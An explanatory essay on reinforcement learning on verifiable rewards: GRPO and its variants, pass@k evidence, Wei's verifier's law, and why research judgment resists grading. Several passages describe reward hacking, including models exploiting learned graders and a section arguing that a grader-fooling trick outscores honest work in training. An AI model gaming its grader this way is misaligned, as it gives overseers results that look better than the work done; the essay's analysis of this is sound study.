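# Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards and the parts of AI research it speeds up

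## The claim that AI improves fastest where results can be checked

Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose results a computer program can check. For example, the model may get a mathematics problem with a known answer or a programming problem with a set of tests, and it earns a reward when the answer matches or the tests pass. AI systems have improved very quickly at this kind of work. One view holds that RLVR is a large part of the reason, and that it does less to improve the judgment a researcher uses to design experiments, interpret their results and choose questions worth asking. Whether this view is right affects how much AI can speed up AI research, because that research involves a good deal of both programming and other work.

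In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and a grader scores the attempt. For a language model, an attempt is one complete response or one whole session of work. A grader is anything that turns the model's output into a score. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal parameters so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. The model learns whatever the grader rewards, so it doesn't need to be shown how to do the task, but someone has to supply the grader.

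### From human preferences to programs

Developers trained early chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model, the grader, to predict which response people would prefer. The first model then trains against those predictions. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the approach to 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT made a two-stage routine common, in which the model first imitates worked examples and then trains on human preferences.

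A model that predicts human opinion makes mistakes, and a model trained on its scores tends to learn to exploit them. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the task's author did not intend. A program that compares a number with an answer key is much harder to fool, though it can grade far fewer kinds of work.

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gave RLVR its name. The team, at the Allen Institute for AI, used it as the last stage of a longer training process and rewarded the model only when a program verified that its response was correct. The training sets for this stage covered school and competition mathematics and precisely worded instructions. In the largest model, the stage raised the score on a benchmark of competition problems from 59.9 to 67.3. The training sets contained no code, and a coding score fell from 97.2 to 95.9.

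Two months later the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how far a model could improve when trained mainly with this method. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without the imitation stage. A program compared the model's final answers with the correct ones, and a compiler ran its code against prepared tests. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Guo and colleagues avoided learned graders for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit flaws in them.

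The later model, DeepSeek-R1, was trained in several stages. A stage aimed at reasoning raised its mathematics score from 59.0% to 74.0%, while its score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of the responses users prefer, fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The final stage added a learned model of human preference as a grader. The Arena-Hard score then rose from 75.6 to 92.3, and the mathematics score barely changed. These results fit the idea that models improve at what the grader scores, but the second gain complicates that idea because it came on a task that no program could check. DeepSeek collected the preference data in Arena-Hard's own prompt format, which may have inflated that gain. The team also used the preference reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

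### What machine learning research consists of

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, sorts more than sixty AI research tasks into six phases. It is modeled on O\*NET, the database that economists use to break American jobs into tasks. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls the ratings subjective. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how its researchers use AI agents (models that carry out multi-step work with tools), adopts the same six phases. The first two columns below closely follow OpenAI's wording.

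| Phase | What it covers | Where judgment enters |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources | Choosing problems worth solving |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Finding an experiment that would answer the question |
| Build | Code and datasets | Less often: tests catch many errors, though code can pass its tests and still make the wrong comparison |
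| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Less often: mostly when a run behaves strangely |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Working out what a result supports |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Saying how strong the evidence is |

Experimental judgment is skill at designing experiments for a given problem and drawing the right conclusions from them. It is used mainly in the design and analyze phases. Research taste combines experimental judgment with skill at choosing which problems are worth solving, so it also involves the decide phase. The boundaries are loose. For instance, deciding whether to scale up a promising training recipe involves both interpreting past results and betting on what matters. Epoch AI divided tasks more finely where they seem to need taste, because people disagree about those tasks.

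In September 2026 OpenAI reported that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced. This small share is weak evidence about the agents' ability to plan, because a one-page plan can take thousands of lines of code to carry out, and researchers may keep the big decisions for themselves regardless of what the agents could do.

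### The claim in its strongest form

The AI researcher Jason Wei makes the boldest version of this claim in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Wei observes that some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Others are harder to check. Anyone can invent a diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people takes years. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks "easy to verify" into five properties, including speed and low noise, and expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at checkable tasks than at others.

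Wei's historical evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and most of those were easy to verify. This supports the half of the law about checkable tasks. But Wei also points out that benchmarks that are hard to grade have trouble becoming popular, so the record contains very few uncheckable tasks to compare with the many checkable ones AI has solved. It therefore cannot show that AI would have solved the uncheckable ones more slowly.

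Guo and colleagues, writing from an engineering perspective, similarly expect machines trained this way to surpass people at any task a verifier can evaluate. They warn that the lack of robust feedback may hold back progress on other tasks, and they regard scaling up the method for tasks such as writing as an open problem.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They are concerned with recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. They argue that most evaluations of progress toward it measure tasks where success is easy to verify. Such tests could mislead because, as Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues observe in a related essay, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, anything precise enough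 to serve as a benchmark is also precise enough to optimize for. If they are right, benchmark scores would rise whether or not judgment was improving.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics provides a striking recent example of rapid progress where results can be checked automatically. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's AI model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture, about the zeros of a function that governs the distribution of the prime numbers, had been open for 167 years. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. Lean is a language that expresses mathematical arguments precisely enough for a computer to verify each step.

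Computers took hours to check a proof that human referees could not have read in a lifetime. Sutherland logged the checks as they finished on the day of release in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 modules compiled without an error, and one independently written checker went through the entire proof in under 28 minutes. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that the code compiled, that several separate checkers accepted the proof, and that the theorem it proved was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Checking that Mathlib's statement was itself correct took human expertise, but specialists in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement.

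The grading was also narrow, because Lean can certify that an argument is correct but not that it explains anything. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that when Alpöge tried to produce a version people could read, it ran past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge dismissed it as unreadable. Picking the problem required no research taste, since mathematicians had long agreed it was their most important one. Fast checking of a finished proof also does not by itself show how much Claude's training on checkable tasks contributed to finding it.

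### Why a lag in judgment would matter

Suppose agents become enormously faster at some parts of research and no faster at the rest. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to this situation. If a share *p* of the work speeds up by a factor *s*, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If half of the work becomes a hundred times faster, research as a whole becomes not quite twice as fast, because the other half still takes as long as before. Even if nine tenths of the work speeds up that much, research becomes only about nine times as fast, and the remaining tenth takes up most of the time.

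The formula assumes that the amount of slow work stays the same, which is doubtful here. A laboratory that can run ten times as many experiments may do as well with worse guesses about which ones to run. Running more experiments can replace some judgment, though less of it when each experiment occupies a large computing cluster for weeks.

### Three questions inside one claim

People who argue about the claim often run together three questions that can have different answers.

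Whether AI's judgment lags now can be measured, but the answer depends on what it is compared with. A model might trail human experts at designing experiments, or it might match them and still be weaker at this than at writing code. AI as Normal Technology describes an early study in which agents wrote two papers and expert reviewers rejected both. The sample is small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers.

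Judgment could lag for reasons other than the lack of a grader. Published papers record the experiments that worked and leave out most of the abandoned ones, so a model that learns from text sees few examples of a researcher changing course. The software that organizes an agent's work may also contribute. In that same study, the agents exceeded strict limits on paper length and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. These failures do not look like a grading problem, because a program can easily check both.

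Even if the lag comes from a lack of graders, it might not be possible to build good ones, because a good verdict on a research decision can take months to arrive, or because models learn to hack any grader that gives a verdict sooner. The lag could also close without a new grader. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between the AI researchers Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, Cotra says that skill learned from games and code, where data is easy to collect, might transfer to areas where it is hard to collect. Narayanan, who is skeptical about rapid progress, agrees that this is the kind of thing to watch for.

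How long a present weakness lasts depends on whether the barrier behind it is contingent, meaning better training can remove it, or durable, meaning it cannot. One barrier in software engineering looks contingent in hindsight. In January 2025 Guo and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1 had improved little over the company's earlier model on software engineering benchmarks, because evaluating each attempt took so long that they had not applied reinforcement learning there at scale. They expected to fix this in later versions. By mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the company said its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The tests for software already existed and were only slow to run, though, while nobody has yet written a test for choosing between two research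 directions.

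## How a checked answer trains a model

Most published RLVR research uses the algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), about a year before it released DeepSeek-R1. The model tries the same task several times, and the algorithm compares the attempts.

### One training step

The training program starts each step by drawing a batch of tasks, and the model then makes a group of attempts at each one. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and picks each token at random according to probabilities it computes, so its attempts at the same task differ. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 attempts per problem, but groups of 8 or 16 are now common.

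Next, the grader scores every attempt. Shao and colleagues used a learned model for this. In RLVR a program does the job, and it usually returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The training program converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better each attempt did than its group's average:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Here *r*ᵢ is the score of attempt *i*, mean(*r*) is the average score in the group, and std(*r*) is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are.

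Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each pass gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If seven of the eight had passed, each pass would get only +0.38 and the lone failure would get −2.65, so an unusual result counts for more than an expected one.

An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to predict how well the model will do, then compares the model's result with that prediction. The second network is typically about as large as the model. GRPO compares the result with the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

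Finally, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to increase this quantity:

*J* = average over attempts *i* of the average over tokens *t* of
[ min( *ρ*ᵢₜ*A*ᵢ , clip(*ρ*ᵢₜ, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *A*ᵢ ) − *β D*ᵢₜ ]

- *ρ*ᵢₜ is the probability that the model now gives to token *t* of attempt *i*, divided by the probability it gave that token when it wrote the attempt.
- *A*ᵢ is the attempt's advantage, which is the same for all of its tokens.
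- *ε* is a small number, such as 0.2. The clip function replaces *ρ*ᵢₜ with the nearer limit whenever it falls outside the range from 1 − *ε* to 1 + *ε*.
- *D*ᵢₜ measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself. It equals *x* − ln *x* − 1, where *x* is the reference copy's probability for the token divided by the model's current one. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise.
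- *β* sets the price of drifting. Shao and colleagues used 0.04.

Because of the product *ρ*ᵢₜ*A*ᵢ, raising a token's probability increases *J* when the advantage is positive, and lowering it increases *J* when the advantage is negative. Clipping limits how much one batch of attempts can change the model. If a token in a passing attempt had a probability of 0.10, raising it beyond 0.12 doesn't increase *J* any further. *J* uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, so a token's probability can still be corrected if it has moved the wrong way, however far it has moved.

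Clipping matters only when developers make several updates from the same attempts. Shao and colleagues made one update per batch of attempts, so *ρ*ᵢₜ was always 1.

### Changes since 2024

Many later projects borrow from a 2025 variant called DAPO. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report on training a small model for an unusually long time, explains two of DAPO's changes. DAPO sets a separate, looser upper clipping limit. With the ordinary limit of 0.2, clipping stops a token with a probability of 0.01 from rising above 0.012, which makes it hard for a rare but useful idea to become more common. NVIDIA used an upper limit of 0.4. DAPO also discards any group in which all attempts pass or all fail.

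The original formula averages within each attempt first, so a token in a long attempt counts for less than a token in a short one. The version of DAPO in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) instead averages over all the tokens in the group at once.

Another variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation. If one answer in eight passes, its advantage is then +0.88 rather than +2.65. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) presents all three algorithms as different ways of handling that standard deviation.

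Researchers disagree about the KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy. DAPO doesn't use one. NVIDIA kept a very small one (*β* = 0.0001) because it made long training more stable, and periodically replaced the reference copy with a recent version of the model so that the penalty didn't hold back progress. NVIDIA suggests that the penalty helps when training starts from a model that can already reason well, as its own did.

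*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple recent version of GRPO from Huawei. It uses eight attempts per task, no KL penalty and one average over all tokens, and it needs no clipping because it always trains on fresh attempts. Some of its scores come from rubrics, since the algorithm accepts any number as a score. GRPO remains the standard that researchers try to beat with new algorithms. In October 2026, *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) reported a variant that outperformed it by 6.0 points on mathematics benchmarks. All this describes open research, and the companies with the strongest models publish little about their training algorithms.

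### How little a pass or fail reveals

If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this a "dead zone", and it covers exactly the problems that a model most needs to learn. A group in which every attempt passes is just as useless. If the model passes a task with probability *p*, a group of *G* attempts contains both passes and failures with probability

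1 − (1 − *p*)ᴳ − *p*ᴳ.

At a pass rate of 1%, only about 8% of groups of eight answers give a training signal, and the other 92% use compute without improving the model.

Even a mixed group reveals little. Information theory measures information in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. On average, a pass/fail score carries

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

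bits. This is at most one bit per attempt, and much less when the result is easy to predict.

| Pass rate | Groups of 8 that give a signal | Groups of 64 that give a signal | Bits per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | Nearly 100% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 8% | 47% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 0.01 |

A model that imitates a worked example gets a correction for every token, but in RLVR it gets at most one bit of feedback for a whole attempt, which can be thousands of tokens long. This is one reason RLVR uses so much computing. NVIDIA used about 16,000 GPU-hours on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

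Partial credit helps because a group of programs that all fail can still contain better and worse attempts. NVIDIA, for example, scored programs by the fraction of tests they passed. It also helps when each attempt takes little computing, because a laboratory can then run very many of them. But a research project that takes a week of computing and ends in a single pass or fail still yields at most one bit of information.

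### One score for hours of work

An agent might spend three hours trying to fix a bug. It finds the cause in the first hour, wastes the second, and fails in the third because a careless edit breaks an unrelated test. GRPO gives every token in the attempt the same negative advantage, so training makes both the correct diagnosis and the careless edit less likely. Working out which choices raised or lowered a score is called credit assignment.

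Averaging over many attempts helps because good diagnoses appear more often in attempts that pass than in those that fail. But a longer task contains more choices to evaluate, and each attempt takes more compute.

Step-level rewards, also called process rewards, address the problem directly. Shao and colleagues tried a version in which a learned model scores each step of the reasoning, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones. In the bug example, the careless edit would get only its own low score, while the diagnosis's high score would partly offset the low scores from the later mistakes.

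Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested step-level rewards on artificial arithmetic problems. Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers reduced reward hacking and improved accuracy on complex problems. They could check the steps because they had generated each problem from a known chain of calculations. In research, the correct intermediate steps are rarely known in advance, and a model trained to grade them makes mistakes.

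A curriculum chooses tasks that the model passes some of the time. Zhang and colleagues recommend tasks that the model usually fails on a single attempt but solves at least once in many attempts, and they advise retesting the tasks as the model improves. Cai and colleagues also help the model with problems it almost never solves. In each round, a stronger model writes solutions to about 20 of these problems, and the model being trained imitates the solutions before reinforcement learning resumes.

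Developers can also build harder tasks from easier ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) links two problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. Rewarding the final answer also roughly rewards the intermediate step, since a correct final answer nearly always requires a correct first one. The method needs a large stock of checkable problems.

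### New ability or better reliability?

A benchmark score can rise because a model solves problems it could never solve before, or because it now reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two with a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it within *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on a single attempt therefore has a 92% chance of solving it within 256 attempts.

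In one study, RLVR-trained models solved more mathematics, programming and image problems than their base models, meaning the same models before RLVR, when each had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On a mathematics benchmark called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's solutions, did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

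A base model given hundreds of attempts might reach some correct answers by guessing. To check, Yue and colleagues read its solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it had rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They checked only a handful of harder competition problems. The programming results showed the same pattern and are more convincing evidence against guessing, because it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of tests by luck.

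Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR mostly helps a model find solutions it could already produce. If this is true in general, the training before RLVR limits what RLVR can achieve, even in programming.

#### Longer training

One reply was that these models hadn't trained for long enough. NVIDIA trained a model for longer on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and following precise instructions, which raised its one-attempt accuracy by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. NVIDIA researchers argued that prolonged training can extend what a model can solve, especially where the base model is weak.

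Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at NVIDIA, tested two of the company's long-trained models question by question in *The Invisible Leash?*, with as many as 16,384 attempts at some puzzles. The later model solved 48 questions its base model never solved, but failed on 175 the base model had solved. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits the idea that there is more to gain in less familiar subjects. Reliability improved far more. On a hard graph-coloring puzzle, the trained model's one-attempt accuracy was 96%, against 12% for the base model, though both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

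#### Why models lose solutions

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts passes, can fall even when training has produced real gains. If a model passes one attempt in eight on a problem, its pass@256 there is already almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it makes the model favor a narrower set of solutions, which may make it miss answers to other problems. In their experiment, going through the training data 20 times instead of 5 raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

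They then trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts. The model would learn nothing from these under GRPO, so they scored each failure −1 without subtracting the group average, which pushed the model away from its wrong answers. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The dead zone therefore comes from GRPO's formula, and other ways of using the same scores can avoid it.

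The full method matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks tested, but the margins were small. They were zero on one benchmark and 0.2 points on another. The largest was 10 points on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or three of its 30 problems. These results support the claim that developers can prevent the losses more strongly than the claim that RLVR adds much new ability.

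#### Where new ability appears

The clearest evidence of new ability comes from models whose entire training the researchers controlled. Zhang and colleagues trained small models from scratch on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems of that length, which the models could already solve given enough attempts. But training on slightly longer problems, with 11 to 14 operations, raised pass@128 by up to 42% on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20. Training on problems that were much too hard for the models didn't help. Skills carried over well to a new setting, such as a different kind of story around the same arithmetic, when examples from that setting made up 1% of the initial training data, but not when they made up 0.1% or less.

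*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) offers a compatible explanation. Models trained on a mix of easy and hard problems improved mainly on the easy ones. The hard problems did the most to extend what a model could solve, but long training on them made it forget how to solve some of the easy ones. These gains and losses can therefore cancel out in a benchmark's total score.

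Other recent measurements show how close that balance can be. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), ordinary GRPO newly solved 5.4% of problems and lost 6.3% of those the base model could solve. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) saw a one-billion-parameter model's pass@256 on school mathematics rise from 94.5% to 96.9%. They interpret this as better reliability, since the model could already solve nearly all the problems. Wu and colleagues found a small net loss for a model of the same family and size on harder mathematics. Cai and colleagues report a gain of 9.8 percentage points at pass@256, where ordinary RLVR lost 0.5, but their method includes solutions from a stronger model, so the gain isn't due to RLVR alone.

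*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that answer questions by searching documents. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the agent trained with reinforcement learning solved 81 of 100 within 64 attempts each. The base model solved 77, and an agent trained to imitate expert searches for the same training questions solved 73. The reinforcement learning agent solved five questions that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The evidence for its advantage over the imitation-trained agent is stronger, with nine questions that only the reinforcement learning agent solved and one that only the imitation-trained agent solved.

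These experiments mostly used short tasks and models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. They don't establish what much larger amounts of reinforcement learning do to the strongest models.

The distinction between ability and reliability also becomes less important as tasks get longer. Suppose a project needs 100 correct steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 0.003% of its attempts, so it would probably fail even if it tried 256 times. At 99% per step, it finishes 37%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real agents can notice and repair mistakes. But greater reliability on short tasks can make a long task possible. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found a related effect in a number puzzle, where trained models combined familiar steps into larger solutions with structures they hadn't seen in training.

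A high pass@*k* is also useful only if someone can recognize the correct attempt. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts are most useful on problems a model solves only occasionally. In programming, an agent can write 256 solutions and keep the one that passes the tests. A researcher who receives 256 experiment designs has no such test and will probably act on one of the first few. Making a model's experimental judgment more reliable would therefore be valuable even if it added no new ability.

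## What makes a research task easy or hard to grade

Experiment designs are harder to grade than programs, and the lack of a known right answer is only part of the reason. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Jason Wei bases the verifier's law on five properties of a task:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
- Fast checking: a check takes a few seconds.
- Checking at scale: a grader can check many solutions at the same time.
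- Low noise: the score closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- A graded score: the grader can rank solutions to the same problem, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

### Five research jobs

Some machine learning research tasks have all of these properties, and others have almost none. Fixing a failing test is among the easiest to grade. Engineers also try to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that training runs constantly use to perform single operations, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. Researchers look for ways to lower validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it didn't train on, with a fixed computing budget. They run ablations, which remove or change one part of a system to find out how much it contributes. They also choose research directions, which means deciding what a team should spend the next year on.

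| Job | Objective truth | Fast checking | Checking at scale | Low noise | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a failing test | Yes, if the test captures the fault | Seconds to minutes | Yes | Mostly, though some tests fail at random | Only if there are several tests |
| Speeding up a GPU kernel | Yes: same output in less time | Seconds to minutes | Yes, but each timing needs a GPU to itself | Mostly, though timings vary a little | Yes, the speedup |
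| Lowering validation loss on a fixed budget | Yes, for that budget | Minutes to days | Expensive: one training run per check | Partly: identical recipes give different results | Yes, the loss |
| Choosing the next ablation | Partly: experts disagree about what is worth knowing | Hours to weeks | Poor: a fair check also runs the rejected options | No | No agreed scale |
| Choosing a research direction | Rarely at the time | Months to years | No | No | Only rough substitutes, such as citations |

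Validation loss is a measure that everyone accepts, but grading attempts to lower it takes a lot of computing. Suppose one step of reinforcement learning uses 64 tasks with eight attempts each, or 512 attempts in total. If grading an attempt means running a ten-second test on one processor, the step needs about an hour and a half of processor time for grading. If it means an hour-long training run on eight GPUs, the step needs 4,096 GPU-hours. Four such steps would use more computing than NVIDIA's entire long training run on a small model.

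The number is also noisy, because training the same recipe from different random starting points gives slightly different losses. If one recipe is better on average by one standard deviation of this variation, comparing a single run of each picks the wrong recipe about 24% of the time. Averaging four runs of each reduces that to about 8% but takes four times the compute. A recipe that wins with little compute can also lose with more, so a laboratory that plans to scale up can choose the wrong recipe even when the scores are precise.

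An ablation produces an objective result too, but that result isn't enough to grade the decision to run it. A well-chosen ablation may show no effect, and a poorly chosen one may reveal something important. To compare the choice with its alternatives, someone would have to run those too and decide which result was the most useful. Information theory provides a partial measure of an experiment's value. An experiment with two possible outcomes yields one bit if researchers consider it a toss-up, but only 0.29 bits on average if they are 95% sure how it will turn out. However, a coin flip also yields one bit. The measure doesn't account for whether anyone needs the answer, which is a large part of what a researcher has to judge.

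The choice of a research direction is hard to grade because a team that spends a year on one direction doesn't find out what it would have discovered in another. The team's success also depends on its skill, its budget and what its rivals publish in the meantime.

Research tasks that require judgment can still be easy to grade. Lowering validation loss, for example, takes a good deal of experimental judgment, but the result is a number. Some engineering, such as writing code that other people can maintain, is hard to grade.

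### Is checking easier than doing?

Much of the law's appeal comes from tasks like sudoku, which take far less work to check than to do. Wei acknowledges that not all tasks are like this. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it.

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who expect checking to be easier than solving are thinking of a biased sample. Computer scientists pay a lot of attention to NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most of them believe that some of these problems are hard to solve. That belief only supports the claim that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check. The post's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning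 one that eventually stops running. Such a program is easy to write, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts. A commenter suggested a more practical example. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but someone who sees only the product must factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

The main reply in the discussion was that a person who requests work can refuse anything that is hard to check. Someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall can ask for a taller one instead of measuring a pile of 6.0000001 inches, and someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program whose halting isn't obvious. Other commenters noted that "verify" can mean determining whether a program computes a particular function, which no method can do in general, or checking a proof that it does, which is easy. A grader can therefore require evidence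 along with the work, as Lean does with mathematics.

This reply is weaker when the producer is trying to fool the checker. The checker has to be right about everything it might receive, while the producer only needs to get one bad piece of work past it. One participant argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. The defender of checking answered that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a fault, and that a fault is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. As evidence, they cited a contest for malicious programs that look innocent, where laypeople could quickly recognize the tricks after an explanation. A third participant objected that pointing out faults one by one never shows that none remain.

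Reinforcement learning resembles the adversarial case, even though the algorithm doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because it reinforces whatever scores well and so tends to find the grader's blind spots. A moderate chance of detection also deters cheating less in training than in a workplace. An employee who fakes results with a 50% chance of being caught is risking a career. In training, a trick that the grader catches half the time still earns an average score of 0.5, which is higher than the 0.3 earned by an honest method that succeeds three times in ten. Developers could score each detected trick at −1, which would lower its average to zero, but the grader would have to distinguish tricks from honest failures.

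Many research conclusions are also hard to check. A critic who suspects a particular flaw in an experiment can run a control for it, but accepting the conclusion requires believing that no important flaw remains, including flaws nobody has thought of.

### Whether the law explains or only describes

The law fits the record of solved benchmarks, though that record contains few uncheckable tasks for comparison. Wei explains the law by arguing that a neural network learns most when developers can make many updates to it, each with a lot of signal, and that tasks with the five properties allow this.

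Speed and scale determine how many attempts a laboratory can grade, and noise reduces the information in each score. In GRPO, a score that gives partial credit lets the model learn from a group of attempts that would all have failed a pass/fail test.

However, Wei's explanation is narrower than the law, because it treats the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to build a reinforcement learning task. If the two are equivalent, the law is almost true by definition for reinforcement learning, but it implies little about other kinds of training. For example, models learned to write fluent prose largely by imitating text, without a grader. The word "proportional" is also imprecise, because nobody has combined the five properties into a single measure of verifiability.

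Factoring shows that a model may not learn a task even when its answers are easy to check. A computer can check a proposed factorization almost instantly and without error by multiplying the factors together. But no published method lets ordinary computers factor the very large numbers used in encryption in a reasonable time. The check doesn't show whether a wrong answer was close, so a model could fail millions of times without learning anything useful.

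Wei suggests that averaging pass/fail results over many problems can substitute for a graded score. For factoring, the average would give a smooth measure of progress as a model moved from small numbers to larger ones, but it wouldn't help with a number on which every attempt failed. Factoring doesn't refute the law, because the law covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". That qualification makes the law hard to refute, since for many open problems nobody knows in advance whether a practical solution exists.

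Being able to check results can also help research without further training. Google's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose solutions, scores them automatically and builds on the best. One problem it worked on was finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. Wei points out that fitting a single problem too closely doesn't matter if the problem is unsolved and valuable enough. In ordinary machine learning it is a fault, because the model has to handle new problems. Wei's point also applies to a kernel that thousands of training runs will use, so a good grader can speed up work on the kernel even if the model learns nothing general from it.

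### Preparing the check in advance

How easy a task is to grade depends partly on preparation. Wei's examples are an answer key for a competition problem and a thorough set of tests for a programming problem, either of which makes slow checking fast. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. A list of famous Dutch soccer players makes it easier to grade answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but a grader still has to look up anyone not on the list.

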